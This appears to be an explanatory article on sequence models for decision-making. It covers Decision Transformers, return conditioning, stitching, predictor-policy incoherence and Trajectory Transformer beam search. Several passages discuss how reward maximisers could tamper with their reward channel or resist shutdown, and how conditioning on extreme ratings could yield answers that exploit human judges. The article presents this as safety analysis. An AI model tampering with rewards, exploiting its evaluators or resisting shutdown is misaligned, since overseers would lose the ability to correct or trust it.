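# Search over learned sequence models and the return of reward maximisation

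## What is a sequence model of behaviour, and what worry did it seem to remove?

Search over a learned sequence model is a machine learning method for choosing actions or text. A model trained on records of past behaviour generates several possible continuations, and a separate procedure scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The method draws on imitation, in which a program copies what people or other programs did, and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. AI safety researchers care how close the method comes to reinforcement learning, because some of the best-known arguments about dangerous AI concern systems that maximise reward.

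### Predicting the next token

A sequence model predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. The items are tokens, integers that stand for pieces of data; in a language model a token is a word or part of a word. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

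Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in the data. A program generates a new sequence by sampling one token from the model's predictions, appending it and repeating. Conditioning means fixing part of the sequence and letting the model predict the rest, as a user does when typing a prompt to a chatbot.

The formula does not require words. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) turned text, images, button presses and the turning forces in a robot's joints into one flat stream of tokens for its model, Gato. Text became integers from a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, and button presses became integers below 1,024. An episode, one complete run of a game or robot task, became a list of time steps in order, each with its observation tokens, a separator and its action tokens. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) uses the same architecture but also includes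 rewards, with one integer for each number in the observation and action and one for the reward. Under that scheme, a robot with 17 sensor readings and 6 motors produces 24 tokens per time step, separators aside, or 2,400 tokens in a run of 100 steps.

A trajectory is the record of one episode, with its states, actions and rewards in order. A model fitted to many trajectories can predict what the agents in the data would do next in a given situation. If it models states and rewards as well as actions, it can also predict what would happen afterwards. The behaviour distribution, also called the model's prior, is how often those agents took each action.

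### Reinforcement learning and the expected-reward maximiser

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a goal, where sequence modelling starts from a record. An agent observes a state and takes an action, the environment sends back a number called the reward, and the state changes. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory. Chance plays a part in most environments, so one policy can earn different returns on different days, and the usual aim is a high return on average. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, puts this objective under the heading of maximum expected utility. In simplified notation it is:

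choose the policy π that maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen while π picks the actions. An expected-reward maximiser is a system that picks the action with the highest average return. Offered a sure 6 or a one-in-twenty chance of 100, it takes the 6, because the gamble is worth only 5 on average.

Many methods learn a value function, which estimates the average return still to come from a given situation. If the estimates are accurate for every available action, the agent can maximise return by taking the action with the highest estimate. Accurate estimates are harder to get in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of trajectories from other policies and cannot try actions itself. If the value function overrates an action that never appears in the data, the policy moves towards that action and no new experience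 corrects the mistake. Murphy describes the usual remedies, which penalise unfamiliar actions or keep the new policy close to the behaviour distribution.

The safety worry about expected-reward maximisers begins with the reward function, which is someone's attempt to express what they want as a number and can fail to capture it. Murphy retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent rewarded for making paper clips, whose best policy may be to turn the whole world into a paper-clip factory, because the reward leaves out everything else people care about. An agent may also tamper with the reward signal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a short proof that if an available action rewires the reward channel so that every later step gives a fixed reward larger than any legitimate one, the policy with the highest expected return takes that action. *Superintelligent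 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes such tampering as a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously.

For much the same reason, the system has an incentive to keep itself running. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a program whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play after somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. In the proof from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reward is zero after shutdown, so the optimal policy resists whenever continuing is worth more than zero. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) points out that this argument doesn't require a built-in survival instinct, and offers a partial solution. A robot that is uncertain what its human values, and treats the human's attempt to switch it off as evidence about those values, can have reason to leave the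 switch working. The worry therefore applies most directly to a system that treats its reward function as certain. The argument also concerns optimal policies, and a trained agent that falls well short of the optimum may neither tamper nor resist.

### The Decision Transformer

In mid-2021, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presented a system that seemed to act well without maximising reward. The system was a transformer, the type of neural network behind the GPT language models, trained on trajectories rewritten as repeating triples of return-to-go, state and action. The return-to-go, or reward-to-go, is the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode. If the rewards over a four-step episode are 0, 3, 0 and 5, the returns-to-go are 8, 8, 5 and 5. Each return-to-go, state or action is a single token, so K time steps make 3K tokens.

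The network learns to predict only the actions. It receives the triples so far, up to the current state, and training moves its prediction towards the action the recorded agent took. This is plain imitation with one extra input, the label for how well the rest of the episode went. Poor episodes are useful too, since their low labels mark them as examples of poor play.

Acting then works by prompting:

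1. The operator writes in a desired return and the starting state.
2. The model predicts an action, and a control program carries it out.
3. The control program subtracts the reward just earned from the target, adds the new state to the sequence and goes back to the model for the next action, until the episode ends.

If the target is 8 and the second step earns a reward of 3, the model generates the third action from a prompt for 5. The operator chooses the target. Chen and colleagues suggest the maximum possible return when the aim is expert behaviour, and Murphy gives the highest return in the training data as an example. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), the usual practice is to start above the theoretical maximum. Work on "upside-down" reinforcement learning had already conditioned on a target return before 2021. Chen and colleagues added the idea of treating the problem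 as sequence modelling, with long histories as context.

The clearest demonstration of the Decision Transformer is a small grid game called Key-to-Door. The agent passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door, and it earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. After training on 10,000 episodes of random movement, which succeeds 3.1% of the time, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. Imitation without the return label succeeded 1.6% of the time, and Conservative Q-Learning, a leading offline method that learns deliberately pessimistic value estimates, succeeded 13.3% of the time. Imitating only the successful episodes worked just as well as the Decision Transformer, at 95.1%, which suggests that the return label helped in this game mainly by distinguishing successful episodes from failures.

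The results on Atari video games were more mixed. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the experience that an earlier agent had gathered, and scaled the scores so that random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | Imitation without return label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
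| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer's figures are averages over only three training runs, and the Breakout runs varied widely. On simulated walking and running robots, where a score of 100 matches an expert, it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning and 46.4 for plain imitation. It was competitive but not far ahead, and it was surprising that such a simple method could compete at all with methods designed for the purpose.

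### Why it did not look like a maximiser

Training a Decision Transformer involves no value function and no critic (a second network that grades actions), as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. It also has no step that adjusts the policy towards higher reward. The loss measures whether the model predicted the recorded action, so flipping the sign of every reward in the data would reverse the labels but leave training otherwise unchanged. When the system acts, it reads a target return and predicts what an agent that went on to earn that much would do next, without comparing options. An operator can therefore ask for a mediocre score, which isn't possible with an expected-reward maximiser. Chen and colleagues found that the return achieved followed the return requested on every task they tried, almost exactly on Pong and on two of the simulated robots.

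Chen and colleagues also conjectured why their system could do without the usual pessimism about unfamiliar actions. Methods that learn a value function and then optimise against it tend to exploit the function's errors. The Decision Transformer does not optimise against any learned function, so it does not exploit errors in this way. If the conjecture is right, it addresses the first half of the safety worry, since exploiting an error in a learned value estimate is much the same process as exploiting an error in a reward function.

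Some writers on AI safety concluded more broadly that agents built from predictive models may be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model trained on the games of chess grandmasters, which plays at grandmaster level because it predicts grandmaster moves. The post calls agents of this type "fundamentally unlike utility maximisers". Actions that were rare in the data tend to stay rare even when they would raise the score, so the model need not learn to resist shutdown just because doing so would help. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* also presents predictors as a possible path to corrigibility, but defines them strictly as models trained on prediction alone, with no later fine-tuning that would make their probabilities less accurate. How well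 conditioning on a very high return fits the spirit of this definition depends on the data and on how much luck the environment contains.

Researchers are still interested in the approach. *Decision Titan* (2026), which aims to give such models a longer memory, credits the original with avoiding many of the instabilities of value estimation by using only supervised learning.

### Adding search

A planner can also use a sequence model to predict the results of actions. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (Janner, 2023) describes two steps. The first is to fit a model that predicts the future from the past. The second is to use that model to predict the outcomes of candidate action sequences and select the sequence with the most desirable result. This second step is search, which means generating several candidate continuations, scoring them and choosing by score. The scorer,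 which rates the candidates, may be the model's own prediction of reward, a value function, a reward model trained on human preferences, a verifier that checks answers, or a language model's judgement of its own output.

A three-move game shows how this differs from conditioning. At each move the player goes left (L) or right (R), so there are eight possible sequences. Suppose the data contain 100 games, and the model also predicts a return for sequences that nobody played.

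| Sequence | Games in the data | Return the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| LLL | 60 | 2 |
| LLR | 27 | 8 |
| LRL | 10 | 3 |
| LRR | 0 | 5 |
| RLL | 0 | 4 |
| RLR | 3 | 8 |
| RRL | 0 | 6 |
| RRR | 0 | 11 |

Thirty games in the data earned a return of 8, and 27 of them began with L. If we ask a well-fitted model for a return of 8, it therefore starts with L nine times out of ten, and it produces LLR with probability 0.9 and RLR with probability 0.1. It makes three predictions without comparing options, and the result is a good game similar to those in the data.

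Searching over the same model means listing all eight sequences and choosing the one with the highest predicted return. This always selects RRR, which nobody has ever played. If the predicted return of 11 is correct, the search has found better play than any in the data, but if it is wrong, the search chose RRR because of the error. The first answer depended on the frequencies in the middle column, but this one does not.

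Longer problems have too many possible sequences to list. Twenty moves with four options each give about 1.1 trillion, so a practical search must choose which candidates to evaluate, and often the sequence model itself proposes them. The behaviour distribution then influences the search again through these proposals, by an amount that depends on the procedure. Researchers soon combined search with sequence models. The Trajectory Transformer, which came out at the same time as the Decision Transformer, learns to predict states and rewards as well as actions. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this model plans over all three with a form of beam search. By 2023, others were running tree search over the outputs of language models.

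In theory, a predictor and a search can together form a pure maximiser. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined and that no computer can run, predicts using every program that fits its history so far, giving shorter programs more weight. In Murphy's account, it then considers every possible course of action, averages over what might happen in each, and takes the action with the highest expected reward up to some horizon. Practical systems fall short of this at every point. Their models learn from a limited stock of behaviour, their searches examine few candidates, and their scorers can be wrong or fail to average over chance. Does a model that only predicts, combined with such a limited search, still become the expected-reward maximiser that conditioning seemed to avoid?

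## Does asking a model for high-reward behaviour amount to maximising reward?

In the three-move game, a request for a return of 8 reproduced the mix of games that had earned an 8 in the past, while the search chose a game that nobody had played. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, makes the difference exact. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use it to write down the policy of a perfectly fitted model that conditions on return:

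P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, g is the requested return and β is the behaviour distribution. P(g | s, a) is how often the agents in the data earned g after taking action a in situation s, and P(g | s) is how often they earned g from that situation across all their actions. Conditioning on g therefore multiplies an action's frequency in the data by how much the action raised the chance of earning g.

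Suppose the agents take a familiar action 99% of the time and a better action 1% of the time. The familiar action reaches the target 10% of the time, and the better one always reaches it. The conditioned model takes the better action with probability 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, whereas a reward maximiser always takes it. Conditioning multiplies an action's probability by at most 1 / P(g | s), so if one run in ten earns the target, no action becomes more than ten times as likely, and an action with zero probability in the model stays at zero.

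This constraint weakens as the target gets rarer, because 1 / P(g | s) grows. If only the rare action reaches the target, P(g | s, a) is zero for every other action, and the conditioned model always takes the rare action.

### When asking is enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the conditioned policy delivers the return that the operator requests. An episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and f(s) is the return requested in situation s. The theorem has three conditions:

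1. Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the runs in the data earn the requested return.
2. Near determinism: whatever the situation and action, the chance that the reward or the next state departs from a fixed rule is at most ε.
3. Consistency: after each step the request falls by the reward just earned, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

Under these conditions, and with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the average shortfall has an upper limit:

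E[f(s₁)] − J ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

J is the average return that the conditioned policy earns. If the environment has no randomness, both ε and the shortfall are zero. If the model's data also include some runs that achieved the best possible return, an operator who requests that return gets an optimal policy. In this special case, asking for the maximum return leads to behaviour as good as maximising it would.

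The guarantee weakens quickly outside that case. In a ten-step episode with a maximum return of 10 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if 10% of runs earn the target (α = 0.1). If only 1% do, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to constant factors, since a model that conditions on a high return also copies actions that were only lucky.

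Coverage can fail even when the environment has no randomness. In one of their examples, the first move leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, each step can earn 1 point, but the agents in the data make the rewarding move only a tenth of the time. On the worse branch, each step can earn half a point, and the agents make the rewarding move half the time. To earn k points, an agent needs k rewarding moves on the better branch, with probability 0.1ᵏ, or 2k on the worse one, with probability 0.25ᵏ. Any request from 1 point up to just under H/2, where H is the number of steps, therefore favours the worse branch. A request above H/2 favours the better branch, because the worse one can't yield that much, but fewer than one run in 10^(H/2) earns such a return. With 20 steps, the data would need about ten billion runs to contain one.

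Dynamic programming, the method behind most value functions, needs examples of the individual steps but doesn't need an example of a whole successful run. It works backwards from the end of the episode and sets the value of each situation to the highest available sum of the next reward and the value of the situation that follows.

The same weakness appeared when Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained neural networks to steer a simulated point towards a goal, using data from a biased random walk. With a penalty zone around the goal, nearly every run that reached the goal lost more in the zone than it gained, and the conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. The models did well when the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal. But dynamic programming isn't always better. On just 25 human demonstrations of a pen-handling task, the Decision Transformer beat both dynamic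 programming methods in the comparison.

### Why conditioning does not combine trajectories

"Stitching" means combining good parts of different trajectories into a better one. A small example, adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, shows why conditioning can't do this in general. All runs have two steps. Some start at A. Half of these go to a dead end, and the other half go to B and take a bad turn, so they all earn 0. Other runs start at C, go through B, take the good turn and earn 1. The best plan from A is to go to B and take the good turn, but no run from A in the data does this.

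Dynamic programming finds the plan by giving B a value of 1 and carrying that value back to A. A conditioned model has no data for "start at A and earn 1", because every run from A earned 0. If the operator requests 0 instead, the model goes to B half the time. The request is still 0 when it gets there, so it takes the bad turn.

A real network might generalise beyond its data, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested stitching in a maze. Some runs went upwards from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. A simple network that saw only the current position did almost as well as dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer, which also reads the history, failed completely because every recorded run from the start had continued to the top. When the researchers added runs that headed to the right from the start, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following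 the most common behaviour until it reached a position from which the recorded runs led to the goal.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, still describes stitching as the Decision Transformer's central limitation. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* lists several repairs, including intermediate waypoints, histories of adjustable length and returns relabelled with a learned value function. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, drop the consistency condition. In each situation, their method asks for the highest return that any run in the data earned from that point on.

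In the example, this changes the request at B from 0 to 1, so the model takes the good turn. But the best recorded return from A is still 0, so the first move remains a coin toss. A second procedure fixes this by working backwards through the data and raising each step's label wherever a better continuation exists. One pass relabels the move from A to B as worth 1, and the model then makes that move every time. Liu and colleagues prove that H − 1 such passes are enough to match the best policy available from the actions in the data in a deterministic environment, but the stochastic case is still an open question.

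The simpler version, without the repeated relabelling, brought uneven gains in practice. Adding it to a Decision Transformer raised the average score on nine simulated-robot datasets from 74.7 to about 76.5. On two medium-sized mazes for a four-legged robot, where stitching matters more, scores rose from 0 to a range of 1.4 to 3.4 out of 100. When Liu and colleagues added a dynamic programming component, the score on one of these mazes reached about 50.

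*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) addresses a more basic fault, that many conditioned models barely respond to the requested return. In its tests on a simulated running robot, the Decision Transformer behaved almost the same whatever the target, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported a close match between requested and achieved returns. Yang and Zhang train a value function alongside the model and penalise the model whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. Over nine datasets, the typical gap between requested and achieved scores fell from 21.4 points for the Decision Transformer to 9.0 for the new system, which scored 85.6 and 76.2 on the two medium mazes.

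These repairs bring conditioning closer to the methods it was meant to replace. Liu and colleagues take a maximum over recorded returns. Yang and Zhang use a learned value function and prove that, if the data cover all actions, their policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit.

### The three-cards game

The model's assumptions about its own later moves are another obstacle. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) illustrates this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds gives a reward of 1. Choosing a heart in the first round gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, whatever follows. Every other sequence gives 0.

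Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. A random player who starts with a diamond wins a quarter of the time, because the next two cards must also be diamonds. One who starts with a heart wins half the time. Since both starts are equally common, the odds that a winner started with a diamond are 1:2. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond with probability 1/3, although the best strategy is to always start with one.

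Yet if the model starts with a diamond, it plays the rest perfectly. The only winning games that start with a diamond have three diamonds, so conditioning on a win makes it play two more. Its first choice depends on how the players in the data would have continued, but it would have continued better than they did. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. The agent behaves as if somebody less competent will make its future decisions, so it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. A larger model doesn't help, because the prediction about the random players is already correct.

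Retraining does help. Douglas and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plays, then trains on the games it won. After the first round of conditioning, a diamond start always leads to a win while a heart start still wins half the time, so each further round doubles the odds of a diamond start.

| Stage | Odds of diamond to heart at the start | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 0.375 |
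| Conditioned on winning | 1:2 | 0.667 |
| After one retraining | 1:1 | 0.75 |
| After two | 2:1 | 0.833 |
| After three | 4:1 | 0.9 |

A planner that knows the rules and averages over outcomes doesn't need such a loop. It compares an average reward of 1 for three diamonds with 0.5 for any sequence that starts with a heart, and plays the diamond immediately.

Douglas and colleagues prove that the loop converges to an optimal policy in any finite game of this kind, provided the original policy gives every action some probability. For a game with a single decision, the policy after k rounds has a simple form:

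πₖ(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × P(win | a)ᵏ

After k rounds of learning from its own successes, the model chooses an action with probability proportional to the action's original frequency, π₀(a), times its winning probability raised to the power k. If one action wins twice as often as another, ten rounds multiply its relative odds by 1,024. A rare action can therefore become common, even though each round involves only prediction.

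Douglas and colleagues trained a small Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and tested it against a random opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When it moved first, the model scored 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on winning. Two rounds of fine-tuning on its own games raised the conditioned score to 0.82 and then 0.83. When it moved second, it scored 0.33 without conditioning, 0.62 with conditioning, and 0.68 after each round of fine-tuning, although it had moved first in all the fine-tuning games.

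They measured incoherence by the KL divergence between the conditioned and unconditioned policies, which is a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the first player, it fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. Play improved, but incoherence did not fall steadily. This is consistent with the theory, because in the proof incoherence vanishes only in the limit.

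The second experiment tested a related fault, in which a model treats its own guesses as evidence. A padlock has 15 switches, and the correct settings of the last five change from game to game. The experts in the data know the code, so their locks open. The model has to guess the last five settings, but then predicts that the lock will open, as if an expert had chosen them. Fine-tuning the model on its own attempts cut the measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its predictions were better calibrated, but it still didn't know the code, so its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

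### Three ways to ask for a high return

How far conditioning moves from the data depends on how the operator chooses the target. The operator can pick a fixed return they would be happy with, or a high percentile of the returns seen so far, such as the 95th. Using a percentile is close to quantilising, where an agent picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary behaviour. The operator can also weight each trajectory by exp(return), so that each additional point of return multiplies its relative odds by about 2.7.

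The three-move game shows how much these choices differ. The model predicted a return of 11 for RRR, which nobody had played. Neural networks seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the model gives RRR a probability of 1 in 1,000 and gives no weight to the other unplayed sequences.

| Request | Probability of RRR |
|---|---|
| A return of 8, which is also the 95th percentile | 0% |
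| Weight by exp(return) | 6% |
| Weight by exp(2 × return) | 57% |
| Weight by exp(3 × return) | 96% |
| A return of 11 | 100% |

The last row shows the same choice that exhaustive search made, but the model reaches it by conditioning alone. If the prediction of 11 is wrong, conditioning on 11 selects that mistaken choice as reliably as search does.

Exponential weighting is also exactly what a certain kind of reward maximiser does. Let π₀(τ) be the model's original probability for a trajectory τ, and R(τ) the return of that trajectory. The KL divergence of a new policy π from the original is:

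KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(τ) × log[π(τ) / π₀(τ)]

Now consider a system that maximises average return minus this divergence, so that it pays a penalty for moving away from the data. Its best policy is

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(τ) × exp(R(τ)) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes three steps.

1. Put both terms of the objective under one sum: E[R] − KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(τ) × log[π₀(τ) × exp(R(τ)) / π(τ)].
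2. Replace π₀(τ) × exp(R(τ)) with Z × π*(τ), which is the same quantity. The sum becomes log Z − KL(π, π*).
3. Log Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

If the penalty has a coefficient λ, the weights become exp(R/λ). The row for exp(3 × return) corresponds to λ = 1/3, a penalty a third as strong. As λ approaches zero, the policy approaches maximising reward over all trajectories to which the model gives nonzero probability. The proof assumes that the policy controls the whole trajectory, as a language model does when it writes a text alone.

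A conditioned model can produce π* without any reward-maximising step. The program first draws a return R with probability proportional to P(R) × exp(R), where P(R) is the model's estimate of how common R is, and then conditions on R. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the same connection for language models, starting from reinforcement learning. It treats "this output is optimal" as an event with probability proportional to exp(reward) and uses the original model as the prior. Bayes' rule then gives π*, which penalised reinforcement learning trains a model to approximate.

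A large system already used exponential weighting in 2022. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network on 41 Atari games, using 4.1 billion steps of play from agents at every stage of learning. Simple imitation would reproduce the beginners as well as the experts. The network therefore predicts the return before the action, and at each step the program draws a return with probability proportional to

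P(R) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

and then an action conditioned on that return. R_low and R_high are the ends of the range of returns, and κ was 10, so the top of the range gets about 22,000 times the weight of the bottom. The factor P(R) keeps the target plausible in the current situation, and nobody has to choose a number by hand for each game.

Excluding the extreme games, the network averaged 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for its training data. It beat the same architecture without return conditioning in 31 of the 41 games. In some games its three best runs far exceeded the best score in the data, although agents trained on a single game remained stronger overall. These figures come from a single training run, but they show that a predictor can perform much better than its data when the program favours high returns at every step.

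### Is conditioning safer?

Image generation illustrates the case for conditioning. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A model that has learned the distribution of real images produces an ordinary cat when asked for one. In the same way, if a model learns from people who never knock over vases and is conditioned on a good but ordinary return, it tends to leave vases upright even if the reward doesn't depend on them. Like resistance to shutdown, deception and tricks that exploit the reward should also be rare in the model's behaviour, as long as they are rare among the runs that earned the requested return.

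Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They contrast it with planning directly on a model's predictions. A planner that picks whichever action leads to the most happy people on camera may choose one that only makes people look happy. An operator could instead use the model to predict the work of a careful human researcher. Hubinger and colleagues also think training is more likely to instil the goal of accurate prediction than most other goals, because prediction is a simple objective.

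Hubinger and colleagues also see serious dangers in conditioning. An operator can condition only on observations, and the model infers what kind of world would produce them. If the likeliest source of an impressive piece of work is another AI system, the model may predict that system's output, including any harmful intentions behind it, and the operator might not notice. Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a possible form of conditioning, so their category includes some systems trained on reward.

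The main reply to the safety case is that policies that earn extreme scores are dangerous largely regardless of which method finds them. An answer that gets an ordinary good rating from human judges probably earned it in an ordinary way. But the highest ratings may go mostly to answers that exploit the judges' mistakes, and a model conditioned on such a rating would then produce those answers. Bayes' rule supports both the case and the reply, because conditioning keeps the model close to the behaviour distribution when many runs meet the target, but not when almost none do.

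Retraining a model on its own outputs can weaken the restraint even with a moderate target. As the model adds its successes to the data, an exploit that was once rare can become common. If the change is gradual, people would have time to notice the exploit and penalise it. Developers could also keep a fixed share of human examples, perhaps half, in every round. Douglas and colleagues suggest designing training data that leave the model unable to carry out certain dangerous plans, but their results suggest that this protection would fade if the model were trained further on its own outputs.

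An extreme request may make a plain conditioned model worse. Liu and colleagues tested one such model on a simulated running robot, using data from a mediocre policy. Its score fell from 43 to 25 when the target rose from 70% to 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. On data that included expert runs, the same increase raised the score from 85 to 91. The plain model had trouble with requests far beyond its examples, which limited what an operator could get by asking for more. Yang and Zhang's method is designed to remove that limit. In their theorem, an extreme enough request yields the action with the highest estimated value, even if the estimate is wrong.

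## How does the Trajectory Transformer plan with beam search?

A Decision Transformer needs someone to choose a target return before it can act, and a bad choice can make it perform poorly. The Trajectory Transformer predicts states and rewards as well as actions, so a planning program can compare possible futures by their predicted reward, without a target return. Janner, Li and Levine (2021) did this in *Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* with beam search, which language researchers had long used to find probable sentences.

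### Writing a trajectory as tokens

A simulated robot's sensors and motors produce continuous numbers, while the model needs a finite vocabulary. Janner and colleagues therefore cut the range of each number into V = 100 bins. With bins of equal width, called uniform bins, a reading s in dimension i of the state becomes

token = ⌊V × (s − low) / (high − low)⌋ + V × i

where low and high are the ends of that dimension's range and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose a joint angle runs from −1 to 1. A reading of 0.25 falls in bin 62, and if the angle is the third dimension (i = 2, because the count starts at 0), its token is 262. The term V × i gives every dimension its own block of tokens, so an angle and a speed never share one. Actions and rewards get their own blocks in the same way. The alternative is quantile bins, which each hold an equal share of the training data and are therefore narrow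 where readings cluster.

Each time step takes N + M + 1 tokens, for N state dimensions, M action dimensions and one reward, so a trajectory of T steps takes T × (N + M + 1). Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 state dimensions and 3 action dimensions, so each step takes 15 tokens, compared with three in the Decision Transformer. The longer encoding lets the model predict each dimension using the ones before it, without assuming that the possible next states follow a bell curve.

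Training maximises the log-probability of the recorded tokens:

L = Σₜ [ Σᵢ log P(sₜⁱ | earlier tokens) + Σⱼ log P(aₜʲ | earlier tokens) + log P(rₜ | earlier tokens) ]

The three terms cover the state dimensions, the action dimensions and the reward at step t. Training treats high and low rewards equally because the model only has to predict them. The network has four layers, which is small compared with language models, and training took about 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor.

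Planning depends on how far ahead the predictions stay accurate, because each predicted state becomes an input to the next prediction and errors build up. Janner and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid. A conventional ensemble of one-step models lost accuracy after a few dozen steps, but the Trajectory Transformer's 100-step predictions looked the same as real movement. A version that saw only one past step did about as well, so the longer history was not the main reason for the accuracy. It helped more when they hid half of the sensor readings at random.

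### Ordinary beam search

A 15-step plan for Hopper takes 240 tokens, counting one extra token per step that the planner needs and that training adds to the data. With 100 options for each token there are 100²⁴⁰ possible plans, far too many to list. *Beam Search Description*, an early account of the planner, describes beam search as a pruned breadth-first search. In its ordinary form it works as follows:

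1. Start from the current state and the last few steps of history.
2. Extend every sequence in the beam by every token in the vocabulary.
3. Add the log-probability of the new token to the running score of its sequence.
4. Keep the B sequences with the highest scores, discard the rest, and return to step 2 until the sequences reach full length.

Janner and colleagues set the beam width, B, to 256. All 100 one-token sequences fit in the beam. Adding a second token produces 10,000 candidates, so pruning begins there, and adding each later token produces 256 × 100 = 25,600.

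Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the final score measures how probable the whole sequence is under the model. The search can still miss the most probable sequence, because it permanently discards any sequence whose early part scores too low. Without changes, beam search imitates the recorded behaviour by producing a typical continuation of it.

### Ranking by reward

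To maximise reward, Janner and colleagues change what the beam ranks by. A reward token comes only once per time step, so the planner can't rank by reward after every token. It first uses the model's probabilities to generate whole transitions, each with a state, an action and the predicted rewards. It then treats each transition as if it were a single token, and keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward. Elbaz and Salzman (2025), in *Portfolio Beam Search*, write out the score of a plan with h steps:

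score = Σₜ γᵗ E[rₜ] + γʰ E[R_h], with the sum running over the steps before h

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, R_h is the reward-to-go from the last step onwards, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. E averages over the reward bins, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. It doesn't average over the different states that might have followed an action, which can cause optimism bias.

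The reward-to-go is the extra token. Without it, the planner would count only rewards inside its short horizon and would miss actions whose rewards come later. Janner and colleagues add the recorded reward-to-go to every step of the training data, and the model learns to predict it as it does the other tokens. Learning this prediction is much easier than learning the value function of the best policy, but the prediction estimates how well the agents in the data went on to do, and the planner may do better. Janner and colleagues accept this because the estimate only guides the search and needn't be very accurate.

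"Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem" justifies ranking plans by reward instead of log-probability by treating a step's reward as the log-probability that the step is "optimal". Adding up rewards then plays the same role as adding up log-probabilities. The exponentially weighted policy π₀(τ) × exp(R(τ)) ranks trajectories by log π₀(τ) + R(τ), so a rare plan needs a higher return to compete. Beam search drops the log π₀(τ) term and ranks by predicted return alone, so the behaviour distribution affects only which candidates the model supplies.

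### Settings and replanning

Under the published settings, the planner looks 15 steps ahead, up from 10 in the early version, and the model sees the last five transitions as context. The planner samples each action dimension from the 20 most likely of the 100 tokens, but takes the most likely token for each state dimension. The search therefore tries different actions but considers only one predicted outcome for each.

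The program searches for a good sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes the new state and searches again. *Sequence modeling solutions for reinforcement learning problems* (Janner, 2022) describes this loop, which engineers call model-predictive control. The later steps of a plan rest on predicted states, and a slip or a small modelling error can make them out of date, so the program replans from the state that actually occurred. The later steps still matter because they determine which first action looks best.

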